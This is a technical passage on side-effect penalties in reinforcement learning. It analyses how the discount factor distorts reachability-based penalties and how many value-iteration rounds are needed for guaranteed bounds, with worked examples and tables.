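Later experiments used longer episodes but didn't vary the discount factor. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells and should leave green patterns undisturbed. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the penalty cut side effects to 28% of those of an agent trained without it on one task, and to 63% on a harder one.

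All of these runs used $\gamma = 0.97$, which gives a half-life of 23 steps. On the harder task, episodes eventually lasted about 780 steps for the penalized agent and 472 for the unpenalized one, so most of an episode lay far beyond the half-life. These runs do not show that a low discount factor is good enough for distant losses, because a SafeLife agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it, so much of the damage happens close by and affects the penalty at once. The experiments varied the number of worlds, the number and complexity of the auxiliary rewards, and the penalty weight, but left $\gamma$ fixed.

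The future-task experiments by Krakovna and colleagues used two discount factors but did not isolate their effect. Agents that computed the future-task reward exactly used 0.99, and agents that estimated it with a neural network used 0.95. In the box world, the first group caused no side effects, while the second caused an average of 0.22 per episode. The lower discount factor may have contributed to this difference, but so may the network's errors.

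In 2022 Turner and colleagues returned to the box world and added a second small world, in which the agent should avoid bumping into a person. They kept $\gamma = 0.996$ and 20-step episodes, but gave the agent a new objective at step 10. Over 1,000 random objectives, the penalized agent outscored an ordinary agent 780 times in the box world and 493 times in the second world. This tests directly whether the agent has preserved useful options, but only options it can reach in the ten or so steps that remain.

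None of these experiments varied the discount factor in a world where an agent can permanently lose an option hundreds of steps away, so the argument for a higher discount factor for such losses comes only from the formulas.

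## How far discounted reachability lies from plain reachability

The formulas for distant losses assumed that every move succeeds, so that each option had a definite distance. If moves can fail, the agent may reach the same option after ten steps on one run, after ten thousand on another, and never on a third. How much discounting lowers the option's value then depends on the whole spread of arrival times. The natural yardstick is the value without discounting,

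$$R_1(x;y) = \max_\pi P\big(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\big),$$

which is the best probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. Call this undiscounted reachability, and write $R_\gamma$ for the discounted version. The proof by Krakovna and colleagues that $R_\gamma$ tends to $R_1$ gives no rate, so it can't tell a designer whether 0.99 is close enough.

### A bound on the gap

Discounting never raises the value, because $\gamma^N$ is at most 1 on a run that arrives and 0 on a run that doesn't. To bound the gap from above, take a policy that achieves $R_1$ and let $N$ be its arrival time. The agent could follow the same policy under discounting, so $R_\gamma$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$. The gap is therefore at most the expected value of $1-\gamma^N$, counted over the runs that arrive. Since

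$$1-\gamma^N = (1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}) \le (1-\gamma)N,$$

it follows that

$$0 \;\le\; R_1 - R_\gamma \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[N \cdot \mathbf{1}\{N<\infty\}\big] = (1-\gamma)\,R_1\,m,$$

where $m$ is the mean arrival time among the runs that arrive. Runs that never arrive add nothing to the gap, because they are worth 0 either way.

The same bound follows without algebra if we read discounting as a probability $1-\gamma$ that the process stops at each step, as *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) also does. The probability that it stops during a trip of $N$ steps is then at most $N(1-\gamma)$.

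Once $(1-\gamma)m$ exceeds 1, the bound is useless. Jensen's inequality gives $R_\gamma \ge \gamma^m R_1$, which is never negative and always at least as strong.

Learning theorists use the same quantity $m$ for a different purpose. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, introduced it as the expected conditional distance, and Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, extended it to games with two players. If several policies achieve $R_1$, the definition takes the one with the shortest mean arrival time. The result is always finite, but it can be very large. Asadi and colleagues give a worst-case bound of $(1/p_{\min})^{|\mathcal{S}|}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. (This presupposes some chance in the world. In a deterministic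 one $p_{\min}$ is 1, and the distance is simply less than the number of states.)

The bound also limits how much discounting can change the penalty. Each loss is a difference of two reachabilities, and discounting lowers both, so the loss changes by at most the larger of the two reductions. Relative reachability at $\gamma$ therefore lies within $(1-\gamma)M$ of its undiscounted value, where $M$ is the largest $m$ over the states and targets involved.

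### Ten successes in a row

To see how large $m$ can get in a small model, suppose a robot has to climb a ladder with ten rungs. Each step up succeeds with probability one half, and a failure drops the robot back to the ground. It eventually reaches the top with probability 1, so $R_1 = 1$.

Let $m_n$ be the mean number of steps for $n$ rungs. The robot first needs $m_{n-1}$ steps on average to get to rung $n-1$, then takes one more step, and half the time has to start again:

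$$m_n = m_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} m_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_n = 2m_{n-1} + 2 = 2^{n+1} - 2.$$

Ten rungs take 2,046 steps on average. The ladder has 11 states including the ground, so the worst-case formula gives $2^{11} = 2{,}048$, only two steps more.

The same argument works for the discounted value. If $v_n$ is the value for $n$ rungs, then $v_n = v_{n-1}\,\gamma\,(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 v_n)$ with $v_0 = 1$, and the solution is

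$$v_n = \frac{(\gamma/2)^n\,(1-\gamma/2)}{1-\gamma+(\gamma/2)^{n+1}}.$$

| Rungs | Mean steps to the top | Value at 0.99 | Value at 0.9999 | Effective horizon for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 0.61 | 0.99 | about 560 steps |
| 10 | 2,046 | 0.04 | 0.83 | about 18,400 steps |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | about 19 million steps |

For ten rungs at $\gamma = 0.9999$, the true gap is 0.17 and the bound is 0.20, which is fairly tight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

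The last column roughly doubles with every rung. To see that no cleverer bound would avoid this, subtract $v_n$ from 1:

$$1 - v_n = \frac{(1-\gamma)\big(1-(\gamma/2)^n\big)}{1-\gamma+(\gamma/2)^{n+1}}.$$

Requiring this to be at most $\varepsilon$ and rearranging gives

$$1-\gamma \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\,2^{-(n+1)}}{1-\varepsilon-2^{-n}}.$$

Each extra rung halves the largest permitted value of $1-\gamma$, so the discount factor must approach 1 exponentially fast as the run gets longer. The gap bound shows that $1-\gamma = \varepsilon/(2^{n+1}-2)$ is sufficient, and for small $\varepsilon$ this nearly matches the necessary condition.

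The length of the shortest route to an option is therefore a poor guide to how much the option counts in a penalty. If the agent destroys the ladder, the loss counts as 0.04, even though the agent was certain to reach the top. The shortest route takes ten steps, which would suggest a weight of $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

### When a gamble outranks a certainty

Maximizing a discounted value can also lead an agent to take the wrong route. Suppose the agent can reach a target by jumping across a gap or walking around by road. Jumping takes one step but works only half the time, and a failed jump leaves the agent in a pit for good. Walking takes 100 steps and always works.

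| | Jump | Road | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.495 | 0.366 | jump |
| $\gamma = 0.999$ | 0.4995 | 0.905 | road |
| undiscounted | 0.5 | 1 | road |

The ranking reverses where $\gamma^{99} = 1/2$, at about 0.993.

Now suppose that an action blocks the road and leaves the jump. The best chance of ever arriving falls from 1 to one half, so the undiscounted loss is 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the loss is about 0.41. At 0.99 the discounted value already came from the jump, so the loss is exactly zero and the penalty misses the damage. If the action instead removes the jump, the loss at 0.99 is 0.13, although the agent can still reach the target with certainty.

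A discount factor close enough to 1 always prevents this. For small $1-\gamma$, a policy's value is approximately its probability of arriving, minus $1-\gamma$ times the expected arrival time over the runs that arrive. The policy more likely to arrive therefore has the higher value, and speed matters only when the probabilities are equal. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for tasks of limited length that end in a single pass-or-fail reward. It shows that every policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1 is a shortest-path policy. The threshold for "close enough" is called the Blackwell discount factor. It is about 0.993 in the example but would be 0.9993 with a road of 1,000 steps, so no single discount factor is safe in every model.

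### What discounting buys

Setting $\gamma = 1$ and computing $R_1$ directly would avoid these distortions, but the Bellman equation would then no longer be guaranteed to have a single solution.

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, give a small example. The agent can move freely between two rooms, $p$ and $q$. From $q$ it can also try an exit, which leads to the target, to a dead end or back to $q$, each with probability one third. Since the agent can keep trying until something happens, the true value in both rooms is one half. The undiscounted equations are

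$$v(p) = v(q), \qquad v(q) = \max\big(v(p),\; \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 v(q)\big),$$

and every number from one half to 1 solves them. If an upper bound starts at 1, it stays there: the value in $p$ is 1 because $q$ has value 1, and the other way round. Each room justifies the other's estimate, and the exit never gets a say. As Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar (2019), in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games*, put it in general terms, the lower bounds converge to the smallest solution, which is the true value, while the upper bounds converge to the largest.

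With discounting, each step around the loop multiplies the value by $\gamma$, so the two rooms can't sustain each other's false values. The only solution is $v(q) = \gamma/(3-\gamma)$, or 0.493 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But the upper bound for $q$ falls slowly from its starting value of 1. It shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round until the exit gives a higher value than the loop, which happens after about 70 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 690 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

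A common reason for discounting in safety problems is to guarantee that the operator is a contraction. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which concerns reaching a goal while avoiding failures, adds a discount factor because its undiscounted operator may not be one. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) also runs a discounted approximation at $\gamma = 1$ for comparison and notes that the contraction guarantee no longer applies there.

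The two rooms form what verification researchers call an end component. This is a set of states, with some of their actions, where those actions never lead out of the set and let the agent get from any state in it to any other. An agent in an end component can stay there forever. Side-effects models have many end components, because every state is one by itself if doing nothing leaves the state unchanged. In the four-state box world, the naive upper bound on reaching "left" from the corner therefore stays at 1, although the true value is 0. End components also complicate certificates for undiscounted lower bounds, because a number can satisfy the Bellman equation and still be too high.

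### Interval iteration

Verification researchers solved this problem by removing the loops before doing any arithmetic. Hartmanns (2021) reports in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that verification tools had treated a small last change as a sign of convergence for roughly a decade before Haddad and Monmege exposed the mistake in 2014. According to Eisentraut and colleagues, an earlier method also iterated on an upper bound, but it converged only in models without end components. Interval iteration works for all finite models. It bounds the largest probability of reaching a target as follows.

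1. Make the target absorbing, so that a run ends once it arrives. Find the maximal end components, meaning those that aren't part of a larger one, and replace each by a single state whose actions are the ones that can leave it. A component with no way out becomes a dead end.
2. Find the states from which the agent can't reach the target at all and fix their value at 0. Find those from which it can reach the target with probability 1 and fix their value at 1. Like the first step, this needs only the graph of possible transitions, not their probabilities.
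3. For all other states, start the lower bound at 0 and the upper bound at 1.
4. Apply the undiscounted Bellman operator to both. The operator preserves order, so the lower bound stays below the true value and the upper bound stays above it.
5. Stop when the two are close enough at the state of interest.

The first step, merging the states in an end component, is safe because they all have the same reachability. From any of them the agent can get to the best exit with probability 1, and without discounting, the number of steps this takes doesn't affect the value. With discounting it does, so one can't merge the states in the same way.

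In the example, the merged room has only the risky exit left. Its upper bound goes from 1 to 2/3 to 5/9 and its lower bound from 0 to 1/3 to 4/9, so the gap between them shrinks to a third of its size in every round. The ladder needs no iteration because the second step finds that the robot reaches the top with probability 1 and records that exact value, whereas the discounted value at $\gamma = 0.9999$ still has to be calculated.

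Why do the bounds meet? Once the loops are gone, every policy ends up at the target or in a dead end sooner or later, and the width is at most the largest probability that a run is still undecided. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove with a proof assistant that after $i \cdot I$ rounds the width is at most

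$$(1-\eta^I)^i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the smallest transition probability, and $I$ is a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of finishing. With $\eta = 1/2$ and $I = 10$, the guaranteed reduction is a factor of only $1 - 1/1024$ every ten rounds. Convergence can therefore still be slow without discounting, and its guaranteed speed depends on the model's own probabilities, whereas with discounting the guaranteed factor is $\gamma$ in any model. Kohlen and colleagues add that most of their test models converged much faster than the theorem suggests.

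### Sound value iteration

After $k$ rounds, interval iteration calculates its upper bound by counting all undecided runs as successes, and its lower bound by counting them all as failures. This makes the bounds looser than necessary. *Sound Value Iteration* replaces these extremes with estimates from the calculation itself.

Take first a model without choices, and remove the states whose value is known to be 0 or 1. For each remaining state $s$, let $x_s$ be the probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps and $y_s$ the probability of still being undecided after $k$ steps. Let $u$ be the highest true value among these states. At the state that attains it, $u \le x_s + y_s u$, since an undecided run can't be in a state worth more than $u$. Solving for $u$ gives $u \le x_s/(1-y_s)$, provided that $y_s < 1$. We don't know which state attains the maximum, but we can take the largest ratio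 over all of them. The smallest ratio is a lower bound by the same argument, and therefore

$$x_s + y_s \min_{z}\frac{x_z}{1-y_z} \;\le\; R_1(s) \;\le\; x_s + y_s \max_{z}\frac{x_z}{1-y_z}.$$

The paper's example is a chain of three undecided states in which the run rarely makes progress. After three rounds, $x$ is 0.00003, 0.003 and 0.3, and $y$ is 0.99996, 0.996 and 0.6. Interval iteration would then give bounds of 0.00003 and 0.99999 from the first state. But the ratio $x/(1-y)$ is 0.75 for all three states, so the new bounds coincide at the exact answer. On a small decision process with the same answer, interval iteration took about 300,000 rounds to reach a precision of one in a million.

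The method is more delicate when there are choices, because the policy that looks best after $k$ rounds depends on the current estimate $u$, and lowering $u$ too far could make a different action better. The algorithm therefore tracks the value at which its choices would change and doesn't let the upper bound drop below it at that stage. In one of the paper's examples, the bound would otherwise have fallen to 0.29, below the true value of 0.5. The method still needs the end components collapsed beforehand.

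The method does not typically give exact answers after three rounds. It was about 20% faster on average over 130 test cases, although for models without choices it never needs more rounds than interval iteration with the same starting bounds. The details are also easy to get wrong. Kohlen and colleagues found an omission in the published pseudocode that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models.

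### Is the undiscounted value the right ideal?

So far we have treated the gap as an error, with $R_1$ as the correct value. That makes sense if the penalty is supposed to measure permanent loss. Undiscounted reachability measures whether the agent could still reach a state, and halving the length of a time step doesn't change it. Using it also removes the small penalties for delay that led an agent to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

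The objection to undiscounted reachability is that it ignores delay. If an action moves an option from 10 steps away to 10,000, and the agent can still reach it with certainty, the undiscounted loss is 0. At one step per second, the delay has grown from ten seconds to nearly three hours. The discounted loss is 0.99 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and 0.63 at $\gamma = 0.9999$.

A slight change to the four-state box world widens the gap between the discounted and undiscounted penalties. Suppose that at each step there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone moves the box from the corner back to the middle. The agent can now get the box to any position with probability 1 if it waits long enough. The undiscounted penalty for the corner push therefore drops from 0.75 to 0, while the penalty at $\gamma = 0.99$ stays at about 0.745. I expect most designers would prefer the discounted penalty here, since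 a box that is stuck for a million steps is lost for any practical purpose.

One alternative is a deadline, which replaces $R_1$ with the best probability of arriving within $H$ steps. Asadi and colleagues show that with $H = m/\varepsilon$, this probability falls short of the undiscounted value by at most $\varepsilon$. By the gap bound, discounting with an effective horizon of $m/\varepsilon$ also falls short by at most $\varepsilon$. A deadline is easy to interpret, and it needs no special treatment of loops because the calculation ends after $H$ rounds. However, the best action then depends on how many steps remain, and the penalty jumps at the deadline. With a deadline of 5,000 steps, moving an option from 10 to 4,999 steps away incurs no penalty, but moving it two steps farther incurs the full penalty.

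Discounting has no such edge, but it combines risk and delay in one number, which is why the jump hid the road. A designer who cares about both could bound $R_1$ and the mean arrival time $m$ separately. Raising $m$ from 10 to 10,000 while $R_1$ stays at 1 would then count as a delay, and blocking the road would count as a risk.

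## How many iterations a guaranteed bound needs

With discounting, a designer can work out in advance how many rounds of value iteration will bring the bounds to a chosen width. That number depends only on the discount factor, the chosen width and how far apart the bounds start. The number of states and the transition probabilities affect the computation in each round but not the guaranteed number of rounds.

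### Why every round shrinks the error

Let $u$ and $v$ be any two guesses at the value function, and let $D = \max_x |u(x)-v(x)|$ be the largest difference between them in any state. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, the two guesses put its value at

$$q_u(a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\sum_z p(z\mid x,a)\,u(z), \qquad q_v(a) = r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_z p(z\mid x,a)\,v(z).$$

The reward is the same in $q_u(a)$ and $q_v(a)$, so it cancels when we subtract, leaving $\gamma$ times an average of the differences $u(z)-v(z)$. Each difference lies between $-D$ and $D$, so their average does too, and $|q_u(a)-q_v(a)| \le \gamma D$ for every action.

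The Bellman operator then takes the maximum over actions, and the two guesses may favor different ones. This can't make the difference larger. In a numerical example from Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, two actions are worth 3 and 5 on one estimate and 4.5 and 4 on another. The individual values differ by 1.5 and 1, but the maxima, 5 and 4.5, differ by only 0.5. In general, if $a$ is the best action according to $u$, then

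$$\max_b q_u(b) = q_u(a) \le q_v(a)+\gamma D \le \max_b q_v(b)+\gamma D,$$

and swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the same inequality in the other direction. Therefore

$$\max_x |(Tu)(x)-(Tv)(x)| \;\le\; \gamma\,\max_x|u(x)-v(x)|,$$

so $T$ is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. Now let $v$ be the optimal value function $V^*$, which $T$ leaves unchanged. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, and after $n$ rounds it is at most $\gamma^n$ times the initial error.

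The proof also covers discounted reachability, where the rewards are zero and the target's value stays at 1, so any two guesses agree at the target. *CertRL* (2020) contains a version of the convergence proof for Coq, a program that checks every logical step, and Kohlen and colleagues mention another for the proof assistant Isabelle.

In some models, each iteration multiplies the error by exactly $\gamma$, so no smaller factor can be guaranteed for all models. With one state, a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, an initial error of 100 falls to 99, then to 98.01. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, credit this worst-case result to Howard (1960) and show that differences between state values often converge faster.

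### Bounds from both sides

The initial error is unknown because it depends on the value we are trying to find. Interval iteration avoids this problem by starting with one estimate that is too low and another that is too high. Both remain valid bounds after every round because averages and maxima preserve inequalities. Each round multiplies the gap between them by at most $\gamma$, by the contraction property.

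For reachability, the lower bound starts at 0 everywhere except at the target, and the upper bound starts at 1. After $n$ rounds, the lower bound counts only arrivals within $n$ steps. The upper bound assumes that an agent still on its way after $n$ steps is already at the target, which is worth at most $\gamma^n$. To get the width down to $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have $\gamma^n \le \varepsilon$, or

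$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

If an auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, its total discounted value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The starting width is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1, and the count becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\big(1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The following table gives both counts for a width of 0.01, rounded up.

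| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Rounds for reachability | Rounds for an auxiliary value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 1,149 | 2,527 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

For discount factors near 1, $\ln(1/\gamma)$ is close to $1-\gamma$, so the reachability count is about 4.6 effective horizons in every row. Each further decimal place of accuracy adds about 2.3 effective horizons. The count for auxiliary values grows faster, from 6.6 effective horizons at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 11.5 at 0.999.

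*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) calls the undiscounted version of this method an anytime algorithm because the bounds are valid whenever it stops. The same is true with discounting, so a program can stop before the guaranteed number of iterations if the bounds meet sooner.

In the four-state box world, both bounds on every target are exact after two rounds if the box starts in the left, middle or right position. A box in the corner stays there, so the true value of reaching any other position is 0. The upper bound on that value is $\gamma^n$ after $n$ rounds, because each round only multiplies the starting guess by $\gamma$. These bounds on lost options are the slowest in the model, and they need the full 459 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$.

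A check of the transition graph would show that the box cannot leave the corner and set the value to 0 at once. But if someone moves the box back to the middle with probability one in a million per step, the check no longer helps. The width for the target "middle" is then $(0.99 \times 0.999999)^n$, which still takes 459 rounds to fall to 0.01.

With auxiliary values, the bounds never meet early. Adding a constant $c$ to the guess in every state adds exactly $\gamma c$ to the result of a round, since every average rises by $c$ and the best action doesn't change. The lower estimate starts at 0 and the upper one at $1/(1-\gamma)$, so after $n$ rounds they differ by exactly $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ in every state of every model. There is therefore no need to iterate the upper estimate separately, since adding this difference to the lower one gives the same result. The last column of the table is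 also exact for this method. Using fewer rounds requires a tighter upper bound, such as one based on the residual.

### What the extra logarithm pays for

The count for auxiliary values is the reachability count plus $\ln(1/(1-\gamma))/\ln(1/\gamma)$. The additional rounds reduce the starting width from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to 1. At $\gamma = 0.999$, this takes about 6,900 rounds, and reducing the width from 1 to 0.01 takes another 4,603.

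Multiplying every auxiliary value by $1-\gamma$ makes the iteration count the same as for reachability. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so the rescaled value is a weighted average of the rewards. It therefore lies between 0 and 1, which gives a starting width of 1.

The rescaled bounds are less precise in the original units. A width of 0.01 on the new scale is a width of $0.01/(1-\gamma)$ on the old one, which is a full step's reward at $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps' reward at 0.999. With bounds that wide at 0.999, a designer can't prove that an action loses the agent a single step's reward. Restoring the old precision requires a width of $0.01(1-\gamma)$ on the new scale, which again takes 11,508 rounds at $\gamma = 0.999$.

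The appropriate scale depends on the penalty. Attainable utility preservation divides by a scale term in the same units as the numerator, so rescaling the values doesn't change the penalty. The later version has no scale term and measures its penalty in units of reward, so the extra rounds matter if the designer cares about differences of a step or two.

Small delays create the same demand for reachability. Moving an adjacent option one step farther away loses $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. To prove that this loss is above zero, it is enough for both reachabilities to have a width of less than half the loss, so the guaranteed count is

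$$\frac{\ln\big(2/(\gamma(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

or 529 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 7,599 at 0.999. At 0.999 this is well above the 4,603 in the table, because the loss is only about 0.001.

### From values to penalties

If the bounds on each reachability are at most $w$ apart, the bounds on the relative reachability penalty are at most $2w$ apart, because truncating and averaging the differences does not widen them. Guaranteeing the penalty to within 0.01 therefore requires a width of at most 0.005 for each reachability. Halving the width takes one more half-life of rounds, which raises the count at $\gamma = 0.99$ from 459 to 528.

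This guarantee is often too pessimistic for a lower bound on the penalty. Consider the corner push. The reachabilities from the middle are exact after two rounds, and only the three upper bounds from the corner still contain an error, each equal to $\gamma^n$. The proven penalty is then

$$\frac{1+2\gamma-3\gamma^n}{4}.$$

It first exceeds 0.6 after 20 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, after 164 at 0.99 and after 1,612 at 0.999.

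For a distant option in a deterministic world, suppose an action permanently cuts off a state that is $d$ steps from the baseline state. The lower bound on its baseline reachability becomes exact after $d$ rounds, when news of the target has traveled back that far. If the upper bound after the action is $\gamma^n$, the proven loss is $\gamma^d - \gamma^n$. It reaches half the true loss when

$$n = d + \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

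which is the distance plus one half-life. For the storeroom 500 steps away, this gives 507 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, 569 at 0.99 and 1,193 at 0.999. A low discount factor therefore saves surprisingly little if the designer still wants to prove that this particular loss occurs. Most of the saving in the earlier table comes from accepting a fixed width of 0.01, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ is far too coarse to detect a loss of $10^{-23}$.

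Proving that a penalty is small can take many more iterations than proving that it is large. Suppose a model has 1,000 states and an action cuts off only one of them. The true penalty is that one loss divided by 1,000. In the lower bound, truncation prevents the other 999 terms from canceling any of the loss. In the upper bound, each of those terms can contribute up to $2w$, although its true value is 0. If all widths are equal, the upper bound therefore needs values about 1,000 times as precise as a lower bound with the same relative accuracy. This adds $\ln 1000/\ln(1/\gamma)$ iterations, or about 690 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6,900 at 0.999. A safety rule that caps the penalty requires an upper bound, so verifying it can take these extra iterations.

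Attainable utility preservation uses an absolute value instead of truncation, which also leaves the width at no more than $2w$. Let $A$ be the average absolute difference over the auxiliary rewards and $B$ the average value of doing nothing, so that the scaled penalty is $A/B$. With lower and upper bounds on both,

$$\frac{A_L}{B_U} \le \frac{A}{B} \le \frac{A_U}{B_L}.$$

The width of $A$ contributes at most $2w/B_L$ to the width of the quotient. The width of $B$ contributes at most $qw/B_L$, where $q = A_L/B_U$ is the proven lower bound on the penalty. The total is therefore at most

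$$\frac{(2+q)\,w}{B_L},$$

or $3w/B_L$ when the penalty is no more than 1. The program can't give any upper bound until $B_L$ is positive, which takes as many rounds as the agent needs steps to reach the nearest reward.

In the box world with a reward of 1 for each step the box spends on the left, $B$ is about 98 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 998 at 0.999. For a scaled penalty width of 0.01, the auxiliary values can therefore have a width of about 0.33 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 3.3 at 0.999. The guaranteed counts are 570 and 5,707 rounds, compared with 917 and 11,508 for auxiliary values to within 0.01. The extra logarithm disappears because $B$ grows with the effective horizon. However, the scaled penalty for pushing the box to the right is $1-\gamma$, which is 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.999$, so a width of 0.01 is too coarse to prove that this penalty is positive.

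Without a reference agent, the future-task reward is $\beta D(s)$ times a weighted average of reachabilities. The interval bounding this reward has width at most $\beta w$ when the current task ends and at most $(1-\gamma)\beta w$ before that.

The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts adds another source of error, because a program has to truncate the infinite rollout. Before truncation, a rollout value is a weighted average of the values along the rollout, so it has the same width $w$ as they do. For reachability, stopping after $k$ steps adds an uncertainty of up to $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a total width of 0.01, split evenly between the two sources, requires 528 rounds for the reachabilities and a 528-step rollout. Comparing the two rollouts at a single fixed step, as Turner and colleagues do, avoids the truncation error.

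### The number of problems to solve

Each run of value iteration handles one target state or one auxiliary reward and returns bounds for every starting state, so a designer can reuse those bounds for all actions and baseline states. The penalties differ greatly in how many runs they need. For a model with 1,000 states, the totals are as follows.

| Penalty | Runs | Values to bound |
|---|---|---|
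| Relative reachability | 1,000, one per target | 1 million |
| Attainable utility preservation, 30 rewards | 30 | 30,000 |
| Future-task reward, no reference agent | 1,000, one per goal | 1 million |
| Future-task reward with reference agent | 1,000, each over pairs of states | 1 billion |

The last row applies to stochastic worlds, where the value depends on the joint positions of the agent and the reference agent. Krakovna and colleagues give a Bellman equation for it over pairs of states. In a deterministic world, one can instead take the smaller of two ordinary reachabilities, which brings the total back to a million.

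Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, bound the work per iteration by a constant times the number of states times the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 states and five actions in each, an iteration would take 5 million multiplications if every action could lead to any state. In a gridworld of that size, where an action usually leads to a single next state, it takes about 5,000.

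On that assumption, bounding all reachabilities to within 0.01 takes about 4.6 billion multiplications at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 46 billion at 0.999. Bounding thirty auxiliary values to the same precision takes about 140 million and 1.7 billion, respectively. An ordinary computer can do any of these computations, so the discount factor is hardly an obstacle for a model of this size.

With a million states, however, relative reachability has a million targets and each round takes a thousand times as long. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total is then $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ multiplications, which take about five days at ten billion per second. At 0.999, the computation takes about 53 days. Different machines can handle different targets at the same time, but the rounds for each target must run in sequence. Adding machines therefore helps more with a large number of targets than with a high discount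 factor.

The number of states also grows quickly with the number of objects, since every combination of positions is a separate state. When Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward on a Sokoban level with three boxes and three coins, their exact method ran out of memory because of the number of states, not the discount factor.

### Measured counts

Rawat measured how the number of rounds grows with the discount factor in random models with 50 states and rewards between 0 and 1. The policy was fixed, so there were no actions to choose. The program started from 0 and repeated the update until the largest error was below 0.001. The counts come from 30 random seeds. The last column below gives the result of the formula for auxiliary values at the same precision.

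| $\gamma$ | Measured rounds | Guaranteed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 88 |
| 0.95 | 180 | 194 |
| 0.99 | 1,075 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | 13,097 | 13,809 |

The formula's iteration count is only slightly too high, by about one half-life in each row. The formula allows for values as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, but random rewards between 0 and 1 average about one half. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest value was 49.7 instead of 100, so the estimate started about half as far from the answer as the formula allows for.

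Rawat could measure the error because the exact answer was available. A program without that answer, using only the simple upper and lower bounds, would need to run the full number of iterations the guarantee requires.

Rawat also gives an example with choices, in which the owner of a machine decides at each step whether to keep or replace it. Getting the values to within 0.01 takes 6 rounds at $\gamma = 0.5$, 59 at 0.9 and 847 at 0.99. At 0.9 the estimates give the right actions from the second round onward, even though the values are still off by almost 4 in that round. Most of the 59 rounds are therefore unnecessary for choosing actions, but a penalty depends on the values themselves.

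### When even the best action takes that long to find

However, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) describes a family of three-state models in which value iteration chooses the wrong action for a very long time. From the first state, the agent can move at no immediate cost to a state that costs 1 per step forever, for a total cost of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Or it can incur a cost of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ at once and move to a state that costs nothing. The second choice has the lower total cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it costs 98.01, compared with 99 for the first.

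Suppose value iteration starts with all costs at 0. After $n$ rounds, it has counted only $n$ steps of the endless cost, and it puts the total for the first choice at

$$\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma}.$$

This stays below $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ as long as $\gamma^n > 1-\gamma$. The wrong choice therefore looks better until

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/(1-\gamma))}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

which is 22 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, 459 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999. This grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, so for these models the extra logarithm reflects real work by the algorithm and not a loose proof.

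Starting from above doesn't help. If all costs start at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the endless cost is right from the start, but the free state's estimate is too high and falls only by a factor of $\gamma$ per round. The wrong choice again looks better until $\gamma^n$ drops to $1-\gamma$. To prove which choice has the lower cost, the upper bound on one cost has to fall below the lower bound on the other. This requires $2\gamma^n < 1-\gamma$, which takes one more half-life, for a total of 528 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$.

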